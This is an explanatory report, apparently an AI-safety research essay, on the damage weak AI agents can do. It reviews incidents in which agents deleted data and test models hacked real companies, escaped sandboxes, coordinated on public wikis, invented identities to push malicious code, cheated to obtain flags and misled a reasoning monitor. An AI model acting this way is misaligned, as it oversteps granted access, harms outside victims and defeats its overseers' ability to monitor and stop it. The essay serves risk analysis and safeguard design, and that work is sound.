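Crane wants companies to make destructive actions require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. This is better than an "are you sure?" prompt, which would have helped only if the agent was mistaken. He also argues that a written rule in the agent's instructions can't be the only safeguard. PocketOS and Yue both had such a rule, and neither rule prevented the deletions.

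People who must approve every action soon stop reading what they approve, so a second AI model could do some of the checking. *DelegationBench* cites work by Serdar and Mertayak in which models that judged proposed actions blocked authorised work far more often than they allowed unsafe work. Such a reviewer would be annoying but fairly safe, at least as long as it didn't share the first model's fault.

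An operator can restrict a key's permissions or keep a separate backup without knowing why the agent did the damage. Deciding where else to use the model is harder, because that depends on the cause. If Yue's harness lost an instruction, its developers can make it keep standing instructions word for word, and the same model may then be fit for other work. If PocketOS's agent tends to remove obstacles with whatever access it finds, moving it from the database to the accounts department would give it different obstacles to remove, such as unpaid invoices and spending limits.

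## AI agents under test that reached real systems

Crane and Yue ran their agents on their own systems. In 2026, agents broke into unrelated companies while developers and evaluators were testing the agents' hacking ability. These models were among the strongest in existence, so the incidents aren't direct evidence of what a weak agent would do. But investigators have published enough detail to tell, for many of the steps, whether the agent needed skill or used an opening somebody had left.

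Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Evaluators usually switch off the filters that stop the public version from hacking, to measure what the model can do without them.

### An open connection that nobody noticed

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. Irregular, an outside evaluator, had built the exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The earliest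 incidents dated from April, and neither company had noticed them.

In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to break into its fictional target and then found a real company with almost the same name. It got into that company's systems, copied credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software. PyPI's security systems removed it within an hour, but by then 15 outside computers had run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's database.

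In the remaining run, an unreleased research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic describes the methods as basic, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that didn't require a login, and it found no use of complex flaws. The two victims it managed to contact before publishing had not noticed anything.

In a September follow-up, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise, but the command did nothing because of a fault in the harness, and it tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it got onto an outside organisation's computer, read a password in a file and used it to gain administrator access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts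 of many kinds and found no other case as serious.

Google's three incidents happened in May, but the company confirmed them only on 18 September. Irregular ran these exercises too. Internet access was again left open by accident, and the fictional company again shared its name with a real one. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's model Gemini guessed passwords in one case until it got in. In the other two, it found credentials left in a public collection of code. Gemini stopped once it realised that the companies were real. According to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), Google says Gemini had thought the three websites were within the scope of its test.

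An OpenAI model did much the same during a test at Irregular. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* quotes OpenAI's description, in which the model apparently used a basic security flaw and credentials it had found to operate a real website. Irregular has confirmed that the same problems on its side led to the incidents with Gemini and with other companies' models. Because they share this cause, the incidents amount to roughly one piece of evidence about carelessly set up test environments rather than several. They are better evidence about the models, since models trained by different companies all used whatever they could reach.

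### How Anthropic's models responded to signs that a target was real

The three models in Anthropic's first report behaved differently once the evidence suggested they were attacking real systems. To find out why, Anthropic reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed what the models saw.

Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that it had found a real website with real users, but continued. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and the site was reachable. When researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, it always admitted that its actions were not permitted. In the reruns, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. Extra evidence that the business was real barely changed that rate, but a banner on the company's system forbidding access cut it to about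 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet around it was simulated, and it never revised that conclusion. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had said so about only 1%. When researchers strengthened the evidence, the model mentioned possible harm more often but acted much as before. It gave up its original route only when they inserted a plain statement that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated substitute in 22% of the reruns.

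The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Much later, it recognised a real company's name and stopped. In July, Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign. But when Anthropic reran the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

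Some of the changes that made a difference were to the models' surroundings. The banner and the operator's note stopped most or all of Opus 4.7's attacks without reducing its skill. When researchers gave the research model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it used the command every time, soon after its target disappeared. These reruns are imperfect evidence because another model invented many of the outside world's responses, but they suggest that a permitted way to give up can prevent harm as well as blocking access can.

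### Internet access given on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, had a similar problem. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download the tools they needed. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in ten of 122 runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, used in 43 of the 122 runs, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

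In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer has to approve it. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files intended to make them, or their AI coding assistants, run harmful code.

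The agent tried to get the maintainer to act on its behalf, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. An earlier agent can therefore give later ones more access than their operators did.

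AISI's set-up was partly responsible. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs an error in the task led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But in some runs, agents behaved this way even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", which suggests granting a wish by means nobody wanted.

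### Flaws that nobody knew about

The attack on Hugging Face took far more skill. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents by letting them reach only an internal service that supplied software packages, but that service was connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents exploited flaws in the service, some of them previously unknown, to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. They also found previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this.

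The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident, 93% came from those 198. Most agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but thought the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

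About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Decoder reports that Hugging Face identified roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one.

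Even these agents took advantage of what other people had left open. One found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the public internet. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the agents took over an unrelated company's public sandbox for running code and used it as a base, though this too required a security flaw. OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring of the models' reasoning for these tests, and it estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how much this mattered.

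Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, thinks the agent stood out because it combined several flaws and kept going into a live system. He says it didn't invent a wholly new method of hacking. Having hundreds of agents also helped, since one could continue where another had stopped.

Anthropic later built a simplified imitation of the attack and made the flaws easy to exploit, so that the result would depend on a model's willingness rather than its skill. None of the eight released models it tested attacked the imitation Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to hack its rewards did so in 38% of runs. The released models presumably had enough skill for such an easy attack, so the outcome in that experiment depended on the model's aims.

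### A wiki that anyone could edit

OpenAI's agents also left messages for each other on public websites, which took almost no skill. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes agents whose web access was supposedly controlled, but who worked out that they could edit wikis. One was DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade before the agents added roughly 17,000 posts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 posts under 3,700 different names over six weeks.

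OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used wikis as message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026), but only after outside researchers had found the posts. The agents shared answers and discussed ways around their restrictions. Willison mentions that they were being tested on web research, while Ars Technica says it was probably a test of hacking.

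Such a board could matter more for a weak agent than for a strong one. It provides a memory that outlasts a single run, and GPT-4o's success with the hidden login page depended on remembering just one step. Once someone has posted an answer, the board also lets other agents copy it, even if they could never have worked it out themselves.

### Faulty tests or misaligned models

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models they had no internet access and asked them to break into something, so the models arguably had reason to treat whatever they reached as part of the exercise. Security specialists in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* also blamed weaknesses in the test environments, and one of them, Aviv Nahum, spoke of "preventable security mistakes".

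Transformer answered that better testing alone won't solve the problem, because models in ordinary use have internet access. Every one of these models had done something its developer didn't want, and the victim is harmed even if the model was confused about where it was. Confusion also doesn't explain every case, since one of the agents in AISI's test carried on after recognising that it was on the real GitHub, the site that hosts the open-source project.

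By September, Anthropic had largely accepted this view. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now blames two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could do harm. Training may be part of the cause. Anthropic left some early exercises in respecting boundaries out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because employees found the resulting model more usable. It now considers this a mistake. It still says that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, and that no model pursued a goal beyond its assigned exercise.

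Anthropic's reruns come close to the test suggested earlier for telling a mistake from misalignment, which was to correct the agent's false assumption just before it acts. Opus 4.7 wrongly assumed it had permission, and it mostly stopped when researchers corrected this. That looks like a mistake, though a reckless one, because the model hardly ever considered whether it had permission. Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse because it continued despite strong hints and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

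People disagree about OpenAI's case in the same way. Woodward told Scientific American that the agent had not "gone rogue", because it did what OpenAI asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, replied that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

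The two explanations are compatible. Closing the connection would have protected the companies in the Irregular cases whatever the model's aims, and even with the connection open, a model that stopped at the first sign of a real company would have done little damage. The agents were misaligned under the definition used here because they pursued their flags in ways their operators did not want.

### How much of this a weaker agent could do

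The table separates what the surroundings left open from what the agents contributed. The last column is a rough judgement, since nobody has measured how much each one mattered.

| Case | What the surroundings left open | What the agents supplied | Which mattered more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Internet connection, a password in a file, no working way to give up | Getting onto the outside computer | Surroundings |
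| Claude Opus 4.7 | Internet connection, a weakly protected company with a matching name | Basic hacking | Surroundings |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Internet connection, a library open to anyone, a scanner that leaked credentials | Great persistence in getting the package published | Both |
| Anthropic's research model | Internet connection, a page that exposed credentials | Basic hacking, a search of about 9,000 targets | Surroundings |
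| Google's Gemini | Internet connection, a guessable password, published credentials | Guessing and searching | Surroundings |
| AISI's test | Internet access given on purpose, a project open to proposals from anyone | Invented identities, sustained attempts at persuasion | Both |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | A shared service with internet access, published credentials, missing monitoring | Finding unknown flaws and combining them, hundreds of agents pooling their work | Skill |
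| OpenAI's agents on wikis | Sites that anyone could edit | The idea of using them for messages | Surroundings |

A run made up of simple steps can still be hard to complete. Mythos 5 decided within its first 70 actions to publish its package, but succeeded only after about 1,400, and it spent most of the time in between trying to get an account. Anthropic's incidents each took 10 to 34 hours of active work. A weaker model might have lost track of what it was doing long before the end.

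The models in these cases were also good at hacking by ordinary standards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that Opus 4.7 averaged 48.6% on AISI's expert-level tasks and GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%. But GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step break-in at a company in only two of ten attempts.

Long routes are much harder because they give an agent more chances to fail. If an agent completes each step with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, it finishes 32 steps 19% of the time, which is close to GPT-5.5's success rate. At 80% per step, it finishes 32 steps less than once in a thousand attempts, but three steps about half the time. These figures are only illustrative, since real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can often retry one. Still, they suggest that weakness reduces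 an agent's chance of success far more on long routes than on short ones.

The incidents include no matched comparison with weaker models, so we can't tell from them where a weaker model would have failed. But in Anthropic's simulations, more skilled models weren't always more willing to cross boundaries. In tasks that an agent could finish only by probing or crossing the boundary of its test environment, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59% and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none. These figures measure attempts rather than successes, and Sonnet 4.6 is far from the weakest model in use.

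Only some of these steps therefore carry over to weak agents. Much weaker models could guess an obvious password, use a published credential, edit an open wiki or message a stranger. They probably couldn't find an unknown flaw or carry out a campaign of a thousand actions. Most of the agents in these tests needed the harder abilities, or at least a lot of persistence, because they started outside the companies they entered. An agent that works for a company starts inside it, as the bank insiders did.

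## How large the harm can get, and what keeps it small

An agent that works inside a company can destroy a database with one command. The losses described so far range from some deleted emails to a weekend of disruption at several car rental firms, and none approached a national disaster. Whether a weak agent could do much worse depends partly on how we measure harm, so it helps to start with a scale.

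### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues built a scale from existing writing on AI systems escaping human control. They read 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, found 40 relevant scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They placed these on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the AI system and any process it has set off, but not repairing the damage already done.

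The scale has three grades. Deviation covers events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, and perhaps great sacrifice. Strict loss of control covers events that are as severe as possible and permanent, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues set the boundary between the first two grades at a loss of about $1.4 billion. They started from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. All 12 of their scenarios involve losses of $30 billion or more. Eight are bounded and four are strict.

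They class the unwanted purchase by OpenAI's Operator as Deviation, along with an earlier case in which a coding agent deleted a database. The incidents of 2026 came later, but they almost certainly belong in the same grade:

| Incident | Severity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | An outage at one company, with trouble for its customers | Deletion took nine seconds; the data came back that Sunday |
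| Yue's inbox | An uncertain number of emails | Ended when she shut down the agent's processes |
| Anthropic's hacking tests | Intrusions at several organisations, several hundred rows of data exposed | Each run ended within about 34 hours of active work, but nobody noticed for months |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Code run on 41 servers | About two and a half days of activity |

Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the PocketOS outage lasted more than 30 hours. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) gives a clearer dollar figure, though no agent acted alone in that case. Moonwell, a cryptocurrency service, used faulty code co-written by Claude Opus 4.6. The code priced one token far too low, which set off a wave of forced sales. Nearly 800 losses of $1.78 million would add up to $1.4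 billion.

A harm can be intolerable and still count as a "deviation". A company could go bankrupt, or a patient could die, without the loss coming near the boundary. The same US assessment used a much lower threshold, $100 million, for events such as floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. An agent that caused a $200 million blackout would cross that threshold but not the one Stix and colleagues chose.

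Their graph also uses one cost estimate for both axes, on the grounds that longer events usually cost more. But the government billing scheme cost $3 million over 18 months, and an agent with a large enough payment account could lose more than that in a minute. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) instead separates cases by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and notes that a permanent loss of control need not lead to extinction.

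### Many small chances

The arithmetic of the Berkeley intruder's many attempts also applies to an agent that can reach many systems. If the agent has probability p of causing serious harm on each of n systems, and the attempts are independent, its chance of causing serious harm on at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance per system | Systems within reach | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
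|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 5% | 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 1 |
| 1% | 400 | 98% | 4 |

If p stands for skill and is small, five times the access has about the same effect as five times the skill, because the result depends almost entirely on n times p. The weak agent with 400 systems is more likely to succeed somewhere than the agent with five times its skill and 20 systems, but it has twenty times as many systems, so the second and third rows are a fairer comparison of access and skill.

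A company can't easily make a model five times as skilled, but it can connect the model to 80 more systems in an afternoon. The extra systems don't increase the risk if the attack needs an ability the agent lacks altogether, because its chance of success on each one is zero.

### Copies that fail together

The calculation assumed that attempts are independent, which is often false for copies of one model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 400 copies each look after one system, and each has a 1% chance overall of destroying it.

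| How the failures are linked | Chance that any system is lost | Average number lost if any are |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 98% | About 4 |
| Partly linked: in one case out of ten, each copy has a 10% chance of failing; otherwise none fails | 10% | 40 |
| Fully linked: in one case out of a hundred, every copy fails; otherwise none does | 1% | 400 |

The average loss is four systems in every row. Linking the failures makes a loss less likely but much larger, and one large loss can be harder to repair than several small ones that affect the same number of systems in total. Railway restored PocketOS's data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting the founder. If 400 customers had needed the same help and staff had handled them one at a time, at 30 minutes each, the last would have waited more than eight days.

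Anthropic's first report gives a small real example of a shared mistake. Anthropic found that in four of the six runs, the agent mistook the same real company for the fictional target. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that agents with the same underlying model can agree on a wrong answer, and this agreement may look like confirmation. A company that has one copy of a model check another's work may therefore get less protection than it expects.

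Buying models from several developers helps, but the models can still make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. These figures probably overstate what the models have in common, because a surprising event makes any two forecasters wrong in the same direction.

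In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested this more directly. They repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers had separately written the same missile-defence program, but used coding agents instead, with 23 models and three programming languages. They then ran a million random inputs through the 48 versions that passed an initial check. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the roughly 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

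Many of these shared failures came from ambiguous or especially difficult parts of the specification. Agents can therefore fail together because of the task as well as the models, and a vague instruction sent to a thousand agents could mislead many of them even if different developers trained them. Diversity still helped. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, average failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. An operator could use such a vote to check an agent's actions, provided the harness waits for the result before it deletes anything or makes a payment.

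### What a rate of six in 141,006 means

Few real-world rates of harmful behaviour are available. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, which is about 0.004%, or 43 per million. Four of the six were against the same company and had the same cause. Counting those four as one event leaves three events, or about 21 per million. Because three is such a small number, the 95% interval is wide, from about 4 to 62 per million.

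Neither figure describes ordinary use, because Anthropic had selected hacking tests in which the model might have been able to reach the internet, and the usual filters were off. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack.

The rate also depends heavily on which runs one counts. Anthropic knew of seven harmful runs when it widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. The wider search found no others as serious, so the rate across those transcripts is about one in 69 million. The rate was much higher in a simulated hacking task that Anthropic built to have no solution within the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of those runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%.

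An operator would learn more by measuring separately how often its agents meet a situation that tempts them to overstep and how often they overstep when they do. Suppose an agent gets stuck and has a harmful way out in one run in 10,000, and agents take it 30% of the time. A million runs would then produce 30 harmful ones. The first rate depends mostly on the surroundings, and the operator can reduce it without changing the model, for example by giving agents a working command to abandon a task.

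### What raises the damage without more skill

These rates don't measure how much damage each failure does, which depends largely on whether anyone can undo the action. An agent needs no more skill to delete a file permanently than to move it to a folder where someone can recover it for 48 hours. Backups help with deletion, but they can't reverse disclosure once strangers have seen a customer list that an agent posted online.

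Shared credentials extend the damage to systems that have nothing to do with the agent's task, as PocketOS's key did. They also make an agent harder to stop. If an agent and 49 other programs use the same key, canceling it to stop the agent also cuts off the other programs, so staff may hesitate while the damage continues.

The harm also depends on how many people rely on the system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* covers a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud computing business. According to a report it cites, engineers let the company's Kiro tool make changes, and the tool chose to delete and rebuild an environment. Amazon rejects this account and blames misconfigured access controls. On either account, the damage depended on what the tool had permission to change. The outage affected cost-management features, but the same action could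 have done far more damage to a service that thousands of companies use to log in their customers.

In the Moonwell case, other programs acted on the wrong price automatically, so the error spread without any person or AI deciding to spread it. Central services can also limit harm. Mythos 5's malicious package reached 15 computers through PyPI, a public software repository, but because everyone downloaded it from there, removing it stopped further downloads.

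Speed matters because people need time to react. If an agent deletes ten records a second and somebody takes five minutes to notice and stop it, 3,000 records are gone. Halving the reaction time would halve the loss. At PocketOS, the whole deletion took nine seconds, so only a barrier already in place could have helped.

Each of these conditions has a fairly ordinary remedy:

| What raises the harm | What limits it |
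|---|---|
| Actions that nobody can undo | A delay before they take effect, backups the agent can't reach |
| One key for many systems | A separate key for each agent, which staff can cancel on its own |
| Services on which many others depend | Testing changes on a small part first, a way to keep working without the service |
| Speed | Limits on actions or spending, automatic stops |
| Many copies with the same flaw | Gradual introduction, different models for work and for checking |

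Limits on time and computing helped end some of the runs in Anthropic's tests. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out. The early version of Opus 4.6 stopped when it reached its run's text limit. Such limits work whatever the agent's aims are, as long as the agent can't change them.

### What skill still buys

The agent's skill still matters, most of all once people notice the damage and try to stop the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tracking early signs of the abilities an AI system would need to escape human control, such as self-replication and resistance to shutdown.

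Staying unnoticed normally takes skill, as it did for the intelligence service that broke into Microsoft. In laboratory tests, models have disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such attempts typically fail in basic ways or get caught. An agent without stealth can still go unnoticed if monitoring is poor. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide what they had done, yet the intrusions went unnoticed for months. One of its newer monitors would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

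A skilled agent can also recover from setbacks. Mythos 5 needed an email address to open its PyPI account, but one email provider after another didn't work. It looked for a phone number, then for money to pay for one, and finally found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. A weak agent would be more likely to repeat the failed step. Its operator might keep it going by restarting it every morning, but a restart alone wouldn't give it a different approach to try.

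Resisting shutdown is harder still. Yue's agent ignored her messages, but it stopped when she ended its processes, and it had no copy running elsewhere. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what it treated as its own code and parameters to new servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models could not reliably complete key steps in doing this outside the laboratory, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computers.

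The report also judged in February 2026 that agents could not yet work alone for long enough to carry out such plans. That protection is weakening, since the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted up to 34 hours and weaker models tend to match earlier leading models within months. But planning over weeks while people change passwords and close connections is still much harder than a long run against a target whose owner hasn't noticed.

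Access can make a single failure severe, but an agent usually needs skill to keep causing harm after people respond. The main exception is harm that continues without the agent, such as damage from a program that keeps copying itself, as the Morris worm did.

### Whether a weak agent could contribute to a catastrophe

One view is that weak agents can cause accidents but not catastrophes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current systems lacked the necessary abilities at the required level, and that a system would have to combine several of them over a long period in the real world. Sienicki and Sienicki explain why evidence of serious disruption is not sufficient evidence for extinction. Extinction would also require the harm to spread widely, people to fail to stop it, and both survival and recovery to fail, and each of these steps needs its own argument. People live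 in many places and conditions, so even a global disaster might leave some of them able to adapt.

The incidents so far fit this view. All appear to fall below the $1.4 billion boundary, and people contained them by ordinary means such as restoring a backup, removing a package or shutting down a process. But they come from a short period when few operators had given agents control of anything a whole country depends on.

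The opposing view is that people can lose control of what they care about without any AI system taking control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Disruption alone can take that ability away, and the paper argues that AI far below superintelligence can cause it. By this definition, the car rental firms lost some control when they couldn't find their bookings. The broad definition makes the claim easier to establish, but evidence for the claim is then not necessarily evidence of catastrophe. The paper also stresses that control comes in degrees, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one.

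A stronger argument for this side is that a disaster might not require a plan. Stix and colleagues describe a future "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough skill and access to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Their argument is about highly advanced systems, so it doesn't transfer directly to weak ones. Sienicki and Sienicki do discuss more limited systems, and write that these can be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

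The two sides disagree mainly about whether a failure could spread through connected systems faster than people can stop it. The Moonwell losses show that programs can pass on an error automatically, and the experiments on shared failures show that many agents may make the same error. Neither shows such a failure spreading through a country's banks or power stations, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there is limited evidence of linked failures among deployed agents.

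There is very little reason to think a weak agent alone could cause extinction, because people would have to keep failing to respond to an opponent that can't adapt to them. A loss above $1.4 billion is easier to imagine. Emptying a payment account holding $2 billion would take no more skill than emptying one holding $2,000, if the agent had the authority and no bank or colleague checked the payments.

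## Is a weak model safe? The argument premise by premise

When a developer decides whether to release a model, it doesn't know who will connect the model to a payment account. But it can measure the model's skill, and the largest developers' safety frameworks depend heavily on capability thresholds. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer's own rules require stronger safeguards or a halt. A model below the threshold faces fewer restrictions because the developer reasons that the model couldn't do the worst things even if it tried.

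### How capability thresholds work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In hacking, a model counts as Critical if it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for a wide range of important, well-protected systems without human help. (A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

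In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, its then-unreleased model. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, the first model to do so.

The wording of this threshold concerns only the model. OpenAI explains it as what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", so an evaluator assumes the access and checks whether the model has the skill. Sharkey and colleagues would call this an absolute capability. OpenAI considers the surroundings later, when it judges its safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how a group of company leaders reviews one report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and another on how well the safeguards work, then assesses the remaining risk.

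Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, lists "capability or usage" thresholds. The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons concern a model's skill, while the one for misalignment also depends on how the model is used. It covers AI systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and have a moderate capacity to act on their own and deceive people. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. A moderately skilled model could therefore cross this threshold without retraining if a company gave it more access. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety.

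Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met even if no single model meets it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, based on the future models it expects and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, is dated one day earlier and says that the model probably does not meet the threshold.

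Google DeepMind also mainly assesses the model. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) count the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework among the frameworks that focus on assessing and reducing risks before release. They argue that measures based on a model's capability profile, which they call model-level governance, are becoming less effective. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind.

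OpenAI has recently given more weight to a model's surroundings. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research. Once employees use a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, although the model's skills have not changed. Each move to a new stage requires a safety review of both the model and the safeguards.

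### The inability argument in full

Developers increasingly set out their reasons for believing that a model is safe in a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes this as a comprehensive, structured argument based on evidence, of the kind that aviation and nuclear power already use. OpenAI treats it as an aspiration, because nobody can yet make such arguments equally rigorous for AI. The inability argument is one possible safety case, and Goemans led the work on a template for it in 2024, covering cyberattacks. Written out in full, it has five premises:

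1. To cause this harm, an agent needs a certain skill.
2. If the model had the skill, the tests would reveal it.
3. The tests do not reveal it.
4. The deployment supplies no substitute for the skill.
5. Nothing relevant changes later.

If all five premises are true, the model can't cause the harm whatever its aims, so nobody has to inspect those aims. But people who say "the model is too weak to be dangerous" usually leave out the premises about the deployment and about later changes.

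The five premises together are also less certain than any one of them. If someone is 90% sure of each, the chance that all five are true is 59% if they are independent, and could be as low as 50% if they are not. If any premise is false, the argument no longer rules out the harm, though the agent would still have to do something harmful and succeed. Leaving that possibility open may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a few hours of lost work, but hardly when it is a pandemic.

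### Whether the harm needs the skill

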